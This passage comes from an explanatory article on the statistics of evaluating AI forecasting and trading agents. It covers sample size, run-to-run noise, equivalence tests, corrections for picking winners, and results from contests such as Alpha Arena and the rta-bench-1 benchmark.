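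The largest question sets can detect much smaller differences. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,417 questions about events in late 2025, using a stored collection of web pages from before the outcomes. One version of Google's Gemini model beat its predecessor by 0.009 in Brier score, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.016. The paper reports that its benchmark can detect differences of 0.004, which is optimistic by the 80% standard. Its published intervals imply that the smallest reliably detectable difference is between about 0.006 and 0.016, depending on which forecasters are compared.

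Gaps of this size are worth finding. Liptay and colleagues point out that an improvement of 0.010 is equivalent to getting ten percentage points closer to the truth on every question, or 50 points closer on one question in 25. Someone relying on the forecasts might never notice the first kind of improvement but could care a lot about the second.

### Outcomes that move together

So far, every question and trade has counted as a separate piece of evidence, but many outcomes depend on the same events. The answers to ten questions about interest rates may all depend on one central bank meeting.

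If the questions come in groups of m, and the correlation between scores within a group is r, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 300 questions cover 30 topics, with 10 questions per topic and a correlation of 0.3 within each topic, they are equivalent to 300 / 3.7, or about 81 independent questions. The standard error is nearly twice as large as it would appear if the grouping were ignored. Adding new topics would help much more than adding questions about the same 30, which could never raise the effective sample above 30 / 0.3 = 100, however many were written.

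A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for at least one language-model test. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for a model's score when treating all 2,500 questions as independent, and 1.62 points when allowing for the translations. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem, and an effective sample of about 700 questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

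Trading records contain even more overlap. Wang's agents made 9,101 purchases and sales, but they decided only once every five trading days over three periods of about a year, so the trades fell on roughly 144 dates. Wang therefore treats decisions from the same day as one group. For the average alpha of all 91 runs, Wang likewise resampled the 18 combinations of model and period instead of the runs. That is better than counting 91 separate results, but the 18 combinations still share only three markets. If the same habit happened to reduce returns in all three, every model with that habit would look bad.

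### Running the same agent again

An agent's score would change if events had turned out differently, and it may also change if someone runs the agent again on the same events. More runs reduce only the second kind of noise. Miller gives a formula that separates the two when a model answers each of n questions K times:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n

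In Miller's example, the variance between answers to the same question is twice the variance between questions. Asking each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

In trading, the noise between runs can be large compared with the differences between models. In Wang's benchmark, returns from two seeds of the same model differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 differed by 8.7. Repeated runs with the same model, period and seed still differed by 5.4 points on average, partly because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The code had also changed slightly between some of those runs.

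If returns vary roughly normally between runs, an average gap of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Under the 2.8 rule, detecting a true gap of 8.7 points between two models then takes about five runs of each, and detecting a gap of 2 points takes more than 80. Wang's comparison ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the top model of 2026 based on a single run.

Running each model 80 times would show which one did better in the 2026 market, but not which one will do better next year, because all 80 runs would depend on the same price movements. A model that tends to buy technology stocks would win every time in a year when those stocks rose. The Sharpe interval of 3.9 units describes the uncertainty about future performance, and only more market history can narrow it.

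Forecasting agents are also inconsistent, but the differences between runs tend to average out over many questions. Liptay and colleagues ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 hard questions. On 38% of the questions, some runs gave the event more than a 50% chance and others gave it less. Yet when they ran the agent twice on 1,367 questions, its Brier score was 0.130 both times. A trading agent's inconsistencies don't average out in the same way, because an early purchase affects how much money it has for every later one.

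Researchers have studied run-to-run noise most closely in coding, where luck was expected to matter less. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in a study of 60,000 attempts, while developers commonly announce improvements of 2 or 3 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs of each agent with typical noise and eight with the lowest noise observed. The 2.8 rule gives the same numbers when it includes both agents' noise.

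*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that setting a model's temperature to zero does not make a coding agent's results repeatable. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks words. Miller also advises against setting it to zero, because scores can then vary less between runs but more between questions, and repeats can't average out the variation between questions. For example, a model that would answer one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may now always get the first right and the second wrong.

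### "Not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

A small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two forecasters. With 99 questions, a study would miss a true 2.5-point gap between two teams about 70% of the time. Metaculus reports that the professionals' lead in 2026 was not significant (p = 0.247) and warns readers not to treat this as a tie. The same caution applies to the *AIA Forecaster* report's claim that its system is "indistinguishable from superforecasters", because the strength of that claim depends on how small a difference the study could have detected.

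To support a claim that two performers are equal, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the two differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. Researchers try to reject both the possibility that the agent is worse by at least the margin and the possibility that it is better by at least the margin. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the two performers are equivalent within that margin. An easy method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each possibility has its own 5% test.

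For Metaculus's 99 questions, the 90% interval is −1.25 ± 1.66 × 1.83, or about −4.3 to 1.8. The whole interval lies between −5 and 5, so the data support the claim that the bots are within 5 points of the professionals. They don't support the claim that the bots are within 2 points, because the bots could plausibly trail by more than 4.

The conclusion depends largely on the margin, which is easy to abuse. A developer who saw the interval first could choose a margin of 5 points and announce equivalence. The margin should be the largest difference that wouldn't matter to the people using the forecasts, and researchers should publish it before the questions resolve. Metaculus did not set one, so the two margins here only illustrate the method. A stricter margin also requires more data. If the teams were truly equal, showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take about 710 questions.

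*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's behaviour has changed, building on a method with equivalence bounds fixed in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If that comparison finds a difference, something is wrong with the test. Anyone comparing trading or forecasting agents could run the same check by entering one agent twice under different names.

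### When the usual error bars fail

The error bars that researchers report on AI tests are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Reducing the true errors to the reported size would take roughly three to six times as many independent results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) addresses one cause by separating variation between repeated attempts at a task from differences between tasks, so that ten attempts at one task do not count as ten tasks.

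Another cause is the normal approximation behind most error bars, including the 2.8 rule. It works well for averages of thousands of results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on smaller samples by simulating models with known accuracy on tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Intervals adjusted for grouped questions also failed when there was little data.

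The usual standard error formula fails most clearly on a perfect score. If an agent gets ten out of ten calls right, the formula gives √(1 × 0 / 10) = 0, as though the agent's accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, a 1927 formula for yes-or-no results, gives a more sensible range of 72% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from a range of plausible accuracies and updates it with the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also finds that, for samples of 10 to 100, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian method called the Jeffreys interval perform best on yes-or-no scores.

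When averaging only a few runs, researchers should replace 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t distribution. For five runs that number is 2.78, which makes the interval about 40% wider, so the five runs per model calculated above for Wang's benchmark are slightly too few.

The usual formula for the standard error can fail when events are rare, even with 100 questions. Suppose each of 100 independent events has a true probability of 1%. One forecaster says 1% every time, and another always says 0%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster has a perfect Brier score and leads by exactly 0.0001 on every question. Because the lead never varies, its estimated standard error is zero, and anyone using the usual test would conclude with complete certainty that the worse forecaster is better.

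## How does picking out the winners create apparent skill?

The standard errors and p-values in the previous sections apply to an agent chosen before its results were known. If a developer tests many agents and reports only the best, the same formulas overstate the evidence of skill, because the selection depended partly on luck.

### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Suppose a developer tests 100 trading strategies for a year, and none has any skill. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, but the measured ratios vary around zero with a standard error of about 1. In a normal distribution, one result in 100 is more than 2.33 standard errors above the mean, so the best of the 100 strategies should have a measured ratio near 2.33. On average, the best ratio is slightly higher, at 2.5, because the top result is occasionally far above the rest.

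The developer can therefore expect to find a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. Its p-value is about 1% if the other strategies tried are ignored, but its expected Sharpe ratio for the following year is zero.

| Worthless strategies tested | Expected best Sharpe ratio after one year | After five years | Chance that at least one looks significantly good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
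| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 22% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | Over 99.9% |

The Sharpe ratio that the best strategy reaches by luck grows slowly as a developer tests more strategies. Testing 1,000 instead of 100 adds only 0.7 to the one-year ratio, so even a very persistent developer would be unlikely to reach 5 by luck.

These figures assume that the strategies succeed and fail independently, but trading agents often hold the same stocks. If the results of any two of the 100 strategies have a correlation of 0.5, the expected ratio of the best one falls from 2.5 to 1.8. A live contest such as Alpha Arena, in which AI models trade real money, also picks out a winner, though from far fewer entrants.

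### Correcting for the number of attempts

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 strategies, each needs a p-value below 0.05% instead of 5%, or a result 3.5 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The chance that at least one worthless strategy passes is then at most 5%, because it can't exceed the sum of the strategies' separate chances (100 × 0.05%). This limit holds however closely the strategies resemble one another.

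Correcting for the number of candidates reduces statistical power. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs a track record of about 8 years for 80% power if it is tested alone, and about 19 years if it is one of 100 candidates.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false winner. A researcher who is choosing several agents for further tests may be willing to accept a few false winners, as long as most of the choices are good. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) therefore proposed controlling the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false winners among those selected. Suppose ten agents have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.035, with the other five above 0.2. To keep the rate at 5%, the researcher would do the following:

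1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the smallest a threshold of 1/10 of 5%, the next 2/10 of 5%, and so on. The first five thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold. Here it is the fourth, because 0.019 is below 0.020 but 0.035 is above 0.025.
4. Select that agent and all those before it.

This method selects four agents, while the Bonferroni correction would select one and an uncorrected 5% threshold would select five. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

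Neither method makes use of how similar the strategies are. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, accounted for similarity by simulating the whole search. The researcher calculates each strategy's daily lead over a baseline, then subtracts that strategy's average lead so that every strategy averages zero. The researcher then draws days at random, using the same days for every strategy, and records the best average lead. This is repeated thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of draws in which the best lead was at least as large as the real winner's. If the 100 strategies were nearly identical, the best lead in each draw would be only slightly larger than the others, and the correction would be small.

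Other corrections apply directly to the Sharpe ratio. Harvey (2013) proposes reducing any reported ratio by a "haircut" that depends on the number of tests behind it. Suppose a strategy has a ratio of 1 over ten years, which gives a p-value of 0.16%. If it was the best of 20 strategies tested, Bonferroni's method multiplies that p-value by 20, to about 3.1%. A ten-year ratio of 0.68 would give the same p-value in a single test, so the haircut is about a third.

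Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for both the number of attempts and returns that are not normally distributed. Their method first estimates the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach by luck:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here V is the variance of the measured ratios across the strategies, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the point below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For 100 strategies with a variance of 1, SR₀ is 2.53, close to the 2.5 above. The method then subtracts SR₀ from the winner's ratio, divides by the standard error (adjusted for skewness and kurtosis), and converts the result into a probability.

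If the winner had a one-year ratio of 3 and normal returns, its deflated Sharpe ratio would be about 68%. Without the correction for 100 attempts, the figure would be 99.9%. The winner would need a ratio of about 4.2 to reach 95%, so in this example the method is stricter than the Bonferroni correction.

*Backtesting and Validation*, a teaching text, tells students to interpret the deflated ratio as a "selection-adjusted probability of genuine skill". This makes the same mistake as reading a p-value as the probability that a result is due to luck. The 68% is the chance that a strategy with a true ratio of 2.53 would have a measured ratio below 3.

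All these corrections require an honest count of the attempts, which often only the developer knows. A reader who sees only the winner can still work out how many attempts would make its result unremarkable. For a one-year Sharpe ratio of 2.5, about 100 attempts would be enough, and a developer with an automated backtest could run that many in an afternoon.

### Lucky fund managers and lucky gamblers

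Thousands of mutual funds have track records, so researchers can count how many look skilled and compare that with the number that luck would produce. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) simulated US stock funds whose true alpha was zero and compared the full range of simulated results with the range of actual results. Few funds had enough skill to cover their costs. When they added the funds' expenses back to the returns, they found evidence of both good and bad managers at the extremes.

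Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated that 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses. They found that a significant share of funds were truly skilled before 1996, but almost none were by 2006.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) applies a similar approach to Polymarket, a large prediction market. Of 13,241 accounts that bet on when events would happen, 7.8%, or about 1,030, made a profit from timing that was significant at the 5% level. Luck alone would produce about 660 such accounts, so most of these accounts were probably lucky. The paper estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% of all the accounts had true skill at timing, and that almost none had skill at predicting whether the events would happen.

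A second test on new data helps separate skilled winners from lucky ones. When *Whether Is Not When* selected accounts by their results in the first half of the data, 22.5% of them were significant again in the second half, compared with 9.0% of the other accounts. Some of the winners were therefore skilled, but someone who copied a winner at random would usually have picked one that did not repeat its success.

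Ranking traders by profit is a poor way to find skill because it favours those who bet the most. The Jerusalem Post describes research that simulated the trading of Polymarket's biggest winners 10,000 times with random outcomes. Only 12% of the winners beat this benchmark, and about 60% of the "lucky winners" lost money on a separate set of events. Traders classified as skilled by a stricter test did better, and 44% of them kept that status in new data. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) also reports the 44% figure, compared with roughly 10% for skilled fund managers. It warns that "skill" here may mean reading injury news faster than other gamblers, or having private information.

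### Where selection gets in

Selection can happen before an agent makes any trades, through the choice of stocks it may buy. In Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, agents trade 56 companies that are large in 2026. Nobody could have known in January 2020 which companies those would be. Equal investments in all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. An agent that bought stocks from the list at random would therefore have beaten the market by about 23 percentage points on average, before costs.

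The list beat the index fund by only 6.2 points in 2022 and trailed it by 0.7 points in 2026. Hindsight would produce this pattern, since it helps most in the years furthest from the list's date. The equal weights may also have affected the gaps.

A biased list of stocks can also make an agent's individual trades look good. The stocks that Wang's agents bought beat the index fund by an average of 1.01% over the next 20 trading days (t-statistic 2.8), but the stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%. Someone who looked only at the purchases could mistake the gain for skill. Wang's matched random baseline avoids this problem because its random stocks come from the same list.

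Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, criticise earlier studies for testing agents on a few stocks, such as Tesla and Amazon, that are famous partly because they did so well. One study used three stocks over three months. Another tested an agent called FinMem on five stocks over six months and reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla. When Li and colleagues reran FinMem on Tesla over the same period with two OpenAI models, they got 0.93 and 0.40, though they had to choose their own trading costs because the earlier studies had left out such details. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over six months is about 1.4, so even the original 2.68 was not statistically significant, before any correction for the choice of stocks.

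Developers also select winners when they try several seeds or prompts and report the best result. If an agent's runs varied as much as those in Wang's benchmark, the best of 20 would be about 8.6 percentage points above the agent's average, enough to lift the worst model of 2026 roughly level with the best. In seven of Wang's 91 runs, the decisions ranked above the 95th percentile of random choices, and in six they ranked below the 5th. A developer who published only those seven runs would seem to have an agent that was excellent at picking stocks.

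Trying many prompts is reasonable, because some may really be better, as long as the developer chooses the prompt using one set of data and reports its results on another.

When losing entrants quit, those who remain can also look skilled. If 1,000 traders decide by coin flip and quit after their first losing year, about 125 will remain after three years, all with perfect records. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found that traders' monthly results on Polymarket were modestly persistent, but they caution that this may reflect which traders remain in the sample.

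The final selection happens when people retell success stories. Since the start of 2025, more than 100,000 Polymarket accounts have lost at least $1,000, nearly twice as many as have gained that much, according to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*. Yet winners get most of the publicity, and a market has little reason to publicise customers who lost everything. The prediction market Kalshi published *these two college students 100xed their initial investment*, an interview with two students who had multiplied their money a hundredfold.

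Some of the stories are also false. The Wall Street Journal examined more than 1,100 TikTok videos and found that Polymarket had paid their creators to show $1.9 million in fake winnings, according to CBS News' *Polymarket launches probe after Wall Street Journal report alleges deceptive marketing* (2026). Polymarket said it was auditing its promotional content.

### Tournament winners are often not the best forecasters

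With enough contestants, the winner of a forecasting tournament may not be among the most accurate. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The best contestant knew these probabilities exactly, the worst was off by 30 percentage points on each question, and the others were spread evenly between them. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won.

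Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A weaker forecaster says either 40% or 60% at random and scores 0.16 or 0.36 on each question, for an average of 0.26. Over 100 questions, that average has a standard error of about 0.01, so the weaker forecaster has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect one.

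If 100 such forecasters enter, the best of them should score about 2.5 standard errors ahead of their average, at 0.235, which easily beats 0.25. Entering additional perfect forecasters would not improve their best score, because they would all give the same answers. The weaker forecasters make different errors, and some of those errors happen to point toward what occurred.

The paradox applies to large fields, and comparing just two forecasters is much easier. In the same model, someone who is typically off by 10 points beats someone who is off by 15 about 78% of the time over 100 questions. More questions also help. *Who has the best probabilities?* calculates that a forecaster who is off by 10 points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions but only a 2% chance over 400.

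Aldous's most striking result depends on some contestants being nearly perfect forecasters. When even the best contestant is off by 10 or 15 points, better forecasters win more often, but less reliably than one might expect. The model also assumes that contestants make independent errors. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so a weak forecaster has fewer chances to win by luckily deviating from the others.

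Real tournaments have found skilled people despite this problem. Aldous quotes Mellers and colleagues (2015), who report that organisers picked the top performers each year and put them into teams of superforecasters. These forecasters stayed highly accurate over the next two years, whereas lucky winners would have fallen back toward the average. Luck cannot explain two more good years across hundreds of questions, though working in elite teams may have helped them.

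### From $35 to $2 million

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting the founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, who said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. People repeat stories about winners, which is a reason to be suspicious of a gain like this. However, the gain is large enough that we can calculate how many people would have to try before one of them did it by luck.

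Going from $35 to $2 million multiplies the stake by about 57,000. At fair odds and with no added deposits, the chance of ever doing so is at most about 1 in 57,000. This follows from Ville's inequality, under which a gambler who makes fair bets and can't lose more than the starting stake has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying that stake by c.

Suppose 57,000 people each start with $35, or about $2 million in total, and make only fair bets. On average, at most about one of them can reach $2 million, however they size their bets. Fair bets don't change the group's expected total, and anyone who reaches $2 million can stop and keep it. If more than one person did so on average, the winners alone would hold more than the expected total, which is impossible because nobody else can have less than zero. Someone who bet everything on a fair coin each time would need 16 wins in a row, which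 has a 1 in 65,536 chance.

Luck is therefore a weak explanation unless tens of thousands of people tried. CBS News reports that millions of people are joining prediction markets. If a million of them had each taken the gamble with the best odds of a 57,000-fold gain, up to 17 could have succeeded. But very few people gamble that way, because they would have to keep risking most of their money even after turning $35 into $100,000.

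The bound also depends on fair odds, and prediction-market prices have known biases. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found that unlikely outcomes were overpriced on Polymarket and likely ones underpriced, so naively buying favourites could have had a positive expected return before costs. Suppose a similar bias on Kalshi gave a gambler an average gain of 2% per bet over 200 bets, staking everything each time. Expected wealth would grow about 52-fold, weakening the bound to roughly 1 in 1,100. That chance is still small, but luck combined with simple exploitation of a bias is a more plausible explanation than luck alone.

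The record itself still needs checking. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a similar figure of roughly $1.9 million, but Agarwal is an investor in Preseen. Agarwal also credits the trades to the co-founder Theo Summer, before the company existed, so it is unclear how much the AI decided. A complete account history would show any further deposits. If Summer had added $20,000 along the way, the money would have grown only about a hundredfold, and the bound would be about 1 in 100. The history should cover every account, because ten separate attempts with $35 each would raise the chance of one success up to tenfold.

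If the record is correct, the profit could have come from speed or from judgment. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AIs can find and bet on hundreds of mispriced markets a week, while a human might need several hours for each. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and similar bots were competing for the rest.

Successful traders on prediction markets also earn money by posting offers and waiting for less careful traders to accept them. Akey and colleagues found this among Polymarket's winners, and two students interviewed by Kalshi said most of their strategies worked this way. Such a trader can profit without forecasting the event better than the market. The timestamps of the trades would help distinguish these explanations. If most of the profit came from prices that moved within minutes of a purchase, the AI was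 probably faster than its rivals. It would be better evidence of judgment if most of the profit came from positions the AI held for weeks while the price slowly moved.

Alexander also met a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to rise and fall with the market. Alexander believes both founders but notes that the 25% could be luck. For a gain of 25%, the fair-bet bound is 1/1.25, or 80%. Anyone can get an 80% chance of that gain by putting all their money into a fairly priced contract that costs 80 cents and pays $1 if an event happens.

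A cautious investor's chance of gaining 25% by luck would be much lower than 80%. A portfolio chosen without skill, with a volatility of 20% a year, would have about an 11% chance of finishing a year at least 25% ahead. With a volatility of 10%, the chance would be only 0.6%. The 25% figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much risk the company took, for how long, and how many other portfolios it tried.

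## Do AI trading agents beat the market or random stock picks?

In public tests, most AI trading agents have earned less than simple baselines such as an index fund or an account that never trades. A few have earned much more, but luck or the kinds of stocks they held could explain most of those gains.

### Six models with $10,000 each

Alpha Arena is a contest run by the US research lab Nof1 in which AI models trade with real money. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade for 17 days without human help. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received recent prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies every two to three minutes, but no news. It then chose whether to buy, bet on a fall, hold or close a position. The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that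 follow a coin's price and let traders take positions worth much more than the money they put in.

Two models made money and four lost a lot, but sources disagree on how much the losers had left. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest, gives percentage returns, converted to dollars here.

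| Model | Final balance (ForkLog) | Final balance (Sina) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,470 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,734 |

Both sources rank the same models first, second and last. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* and Sina also both report a 63% loss for OpenAI's model. An account that never traded would have finished third.

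Borrowing increased the effect of luck on the results. On 20 October, Claude's account was worth $12,296, a gain of 23%, slightly more than the gain that won Qwen the contest two weeks later. About three quarters of Claude's profit came from a single bitcoin purchase, although bitcoin's price had risen only 2.6% since that purchase. Claude's positions were worth about $91,000, more than seven times its account, so a 5% fall in the three coins it held would have cost it about 37% of its money. By the end of the contest, Claude had lost at least 31% of its starting balance.

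Nof1 warned during the contest that "early successes may be the result of luck" and that one short season had little statistical power. The models' ranking had already changed from one test run to the next. Nof1's design choices probably increased the role of luck. In early test runs, the agents traded so often that fees dominated their results, so Nof1 told them to take fewer, larger positions and let them borrow. This reduced costs but made each result depend on fewer bets. Qwen made only 43 trades in the whole season, according to Sina, while Gemini made 238.

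### Random traders in the same market

On 27 October, a week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) estimated how often a trader with no skill would have done as well, by simulating random trading in the same six coins with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. This matched random baseline takes roughly as much risk as the models did, but randomises what is bought and when. Random trading did as well as the leading model in about 10% of simulations.

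The 10% figure appears to be the chance that a single random trader would match the leader, because Ross compares the models with a distribution of individual random results. But the leader was the best of six models, and the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would match it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the models often bet on the same coins and so their results weren't independent. Even if the 10% already allowed for picking the best of six, it would not be significant at the 5% level.

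The date of the comparison also matters, because people became interested in the contest when the leaders were far ahead. A simple random walk is about twice as likely to reach a high level at some point as it is to end above it. So if 10% of random traders finished the simulation as far ahead as the leader, roughly 20% would have been that far ahead at some point.

The market then reversed, and most of the gains disappeared. Ross concluded that none of the models had done better than random trading. The four large losses don't show that the models did worse than random trading either, because traders who borrow this heavily often lose most of their money through bad luck alone.

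### Later contests

Nof1 held another round, Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Sina reports that eight models traded tokens that track the Nasdaq 100 index and six technology stocks, including Tesla and Nvidia. Each model managed four accounts of $10,000 each. One account had no special rules, one required the model to sell losing positions quickly, one let it see its rivals' balances and rankings, and one let it borrow more. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the combined balance of all 32 fell by about a third.

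xAI's Grok 4.20 won, gaining 34.59% in the account where it could see its rivals and 12.11% across all four accounts. If the overall figure is a simple average, the other three accounts averaged a gain of only 4.6%. The 34.59% is the best of 32 results, so it needs a correction for selection.

*Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*, a Finviz article based on a post on X, reports that Grok 4.20 was the only model to make money overall. A profit across four accounts is better evidence than a profit in one, but Grok ran all four over the same few weeks, so a lucky preference for one stock could have helped every account.

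Qwen did not repeat its success in Season 1.5, and if Finviz is right, it lost money overall. It had traded rarely in the first season, but it made 1,418 trades in one of its new accounts, compared with 158 by Grok 4.20 under the same instructions. Some of the trading habits seen in the first season may therefore have depended as much on the market or the prompt as on the model.

The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests for AI models, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A profitable model in every contest is weak evidence of skill, because if eight models each had an independent 30% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 94% of the time.

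HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a contest with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Ten models started with $100,000 each in April 2026 and traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index at live prices for six weeks. Qwen gained the most, at 9.9%, and DeepSeek lost the most, at 15.1%. Three models made clear gains and two roughly broke even, so an account that never traded would have finished between fourth and sixth.

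Versions of Qwen won both this contest and the first Alpha Arena season. The repeat win could be luck, because Qwen had two chances to win again after the first season. If all entrants were equally likely to win each contest, Qwen had about a 21% chance of winning at least one of the two later ones.

The business school also found that the best reasoners in its other tests did not always trade best. The school suggests that ordinary benchmarks miss abilities that trading requires. Another explanation is that the better models did have an advantage, but six weeks was too short to distinguish it from luck.

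### Short tests or remembered markets

All of these contests were too short to detect a realistic amount of skill. By the 2.8 rule, a 17-day contest can reliably detect skill only if the true Sharpe ratio is about 13 or more. Even a ratio of 2 would be excellent over many years.

A longer test usually has to use past data, but a language model's training data may include what happened. Wang explains that earlier benchmarks could not both cover a long period and avoid events in the models' training data. StockBench replays only the months after the models' training ended, so its sample is short, and it covers only one market. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days on live prices, but the live test can't be repeated over the same days for a new model. FinSABER, the backtest by Li, Kim and colleagues, covers two decades and more than 100 securities, but the models' training data includes information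 about those years.

| Test | Length | Smallest Sharpe ratio it can reliably detect | Could the models remember the outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | 13 | No |
| HKU Business School | Six weeks | 8.2 | No |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days | 6.3 | No |
| One market period in Wang's benchmark | About a year | 2.8 | In 2020 and 2022 |
| FinSABER | Two decades | 0.6 | Yes |

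Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, uses three periods of about a year and is designed to measure the effect of memory rather than avoid it. It also counts hundreds of separate trades in each run, which provide more information than the final return alone.

### How rta-bench-1 works

The benchmark replays three stretches of the US stock market. An S&P 500 index fund gained 12.1% in the first, from January to November 2026, and lost 18.6% in the second, the falling market of 2022. The last covers 2020, when the fund lost a third of its value in 23 trading days but ended the year up 17.2%.

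An agent starts each period with $100,000 and makes decisions after every fifth trading day. It sees the state of the market, its portfolio, and price data and recent headlines for 56 large companies. It replies with a list of orders, which the simulator carries out at the next morning's opening prices after subtracting trading costs. The agent can hold up to ten stocks, and spare cash earns interest. In the main study, it can't borrow or bet on falling prices.

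Each agent trades in two modes, named and blind. Named runs show the real companies and dates. Blind runs replace these with codes, rescale every stock's price to start at 100, and mask names in the headlines, so the model is less likely to recognise a market from its training data.

Wang tested six small and mid-size models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in 91 runs, 48 blind and 43 named. The models' returns below are averages over their blind runs.

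| Trader | 2026 rally | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| S&P 500 index fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |
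| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

No model matched the index fund in 2026, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat it in 2020. A trend-following rule earned more than every agent in both years. The rule buys stocks whose recent average price has risen above their longer-term average.

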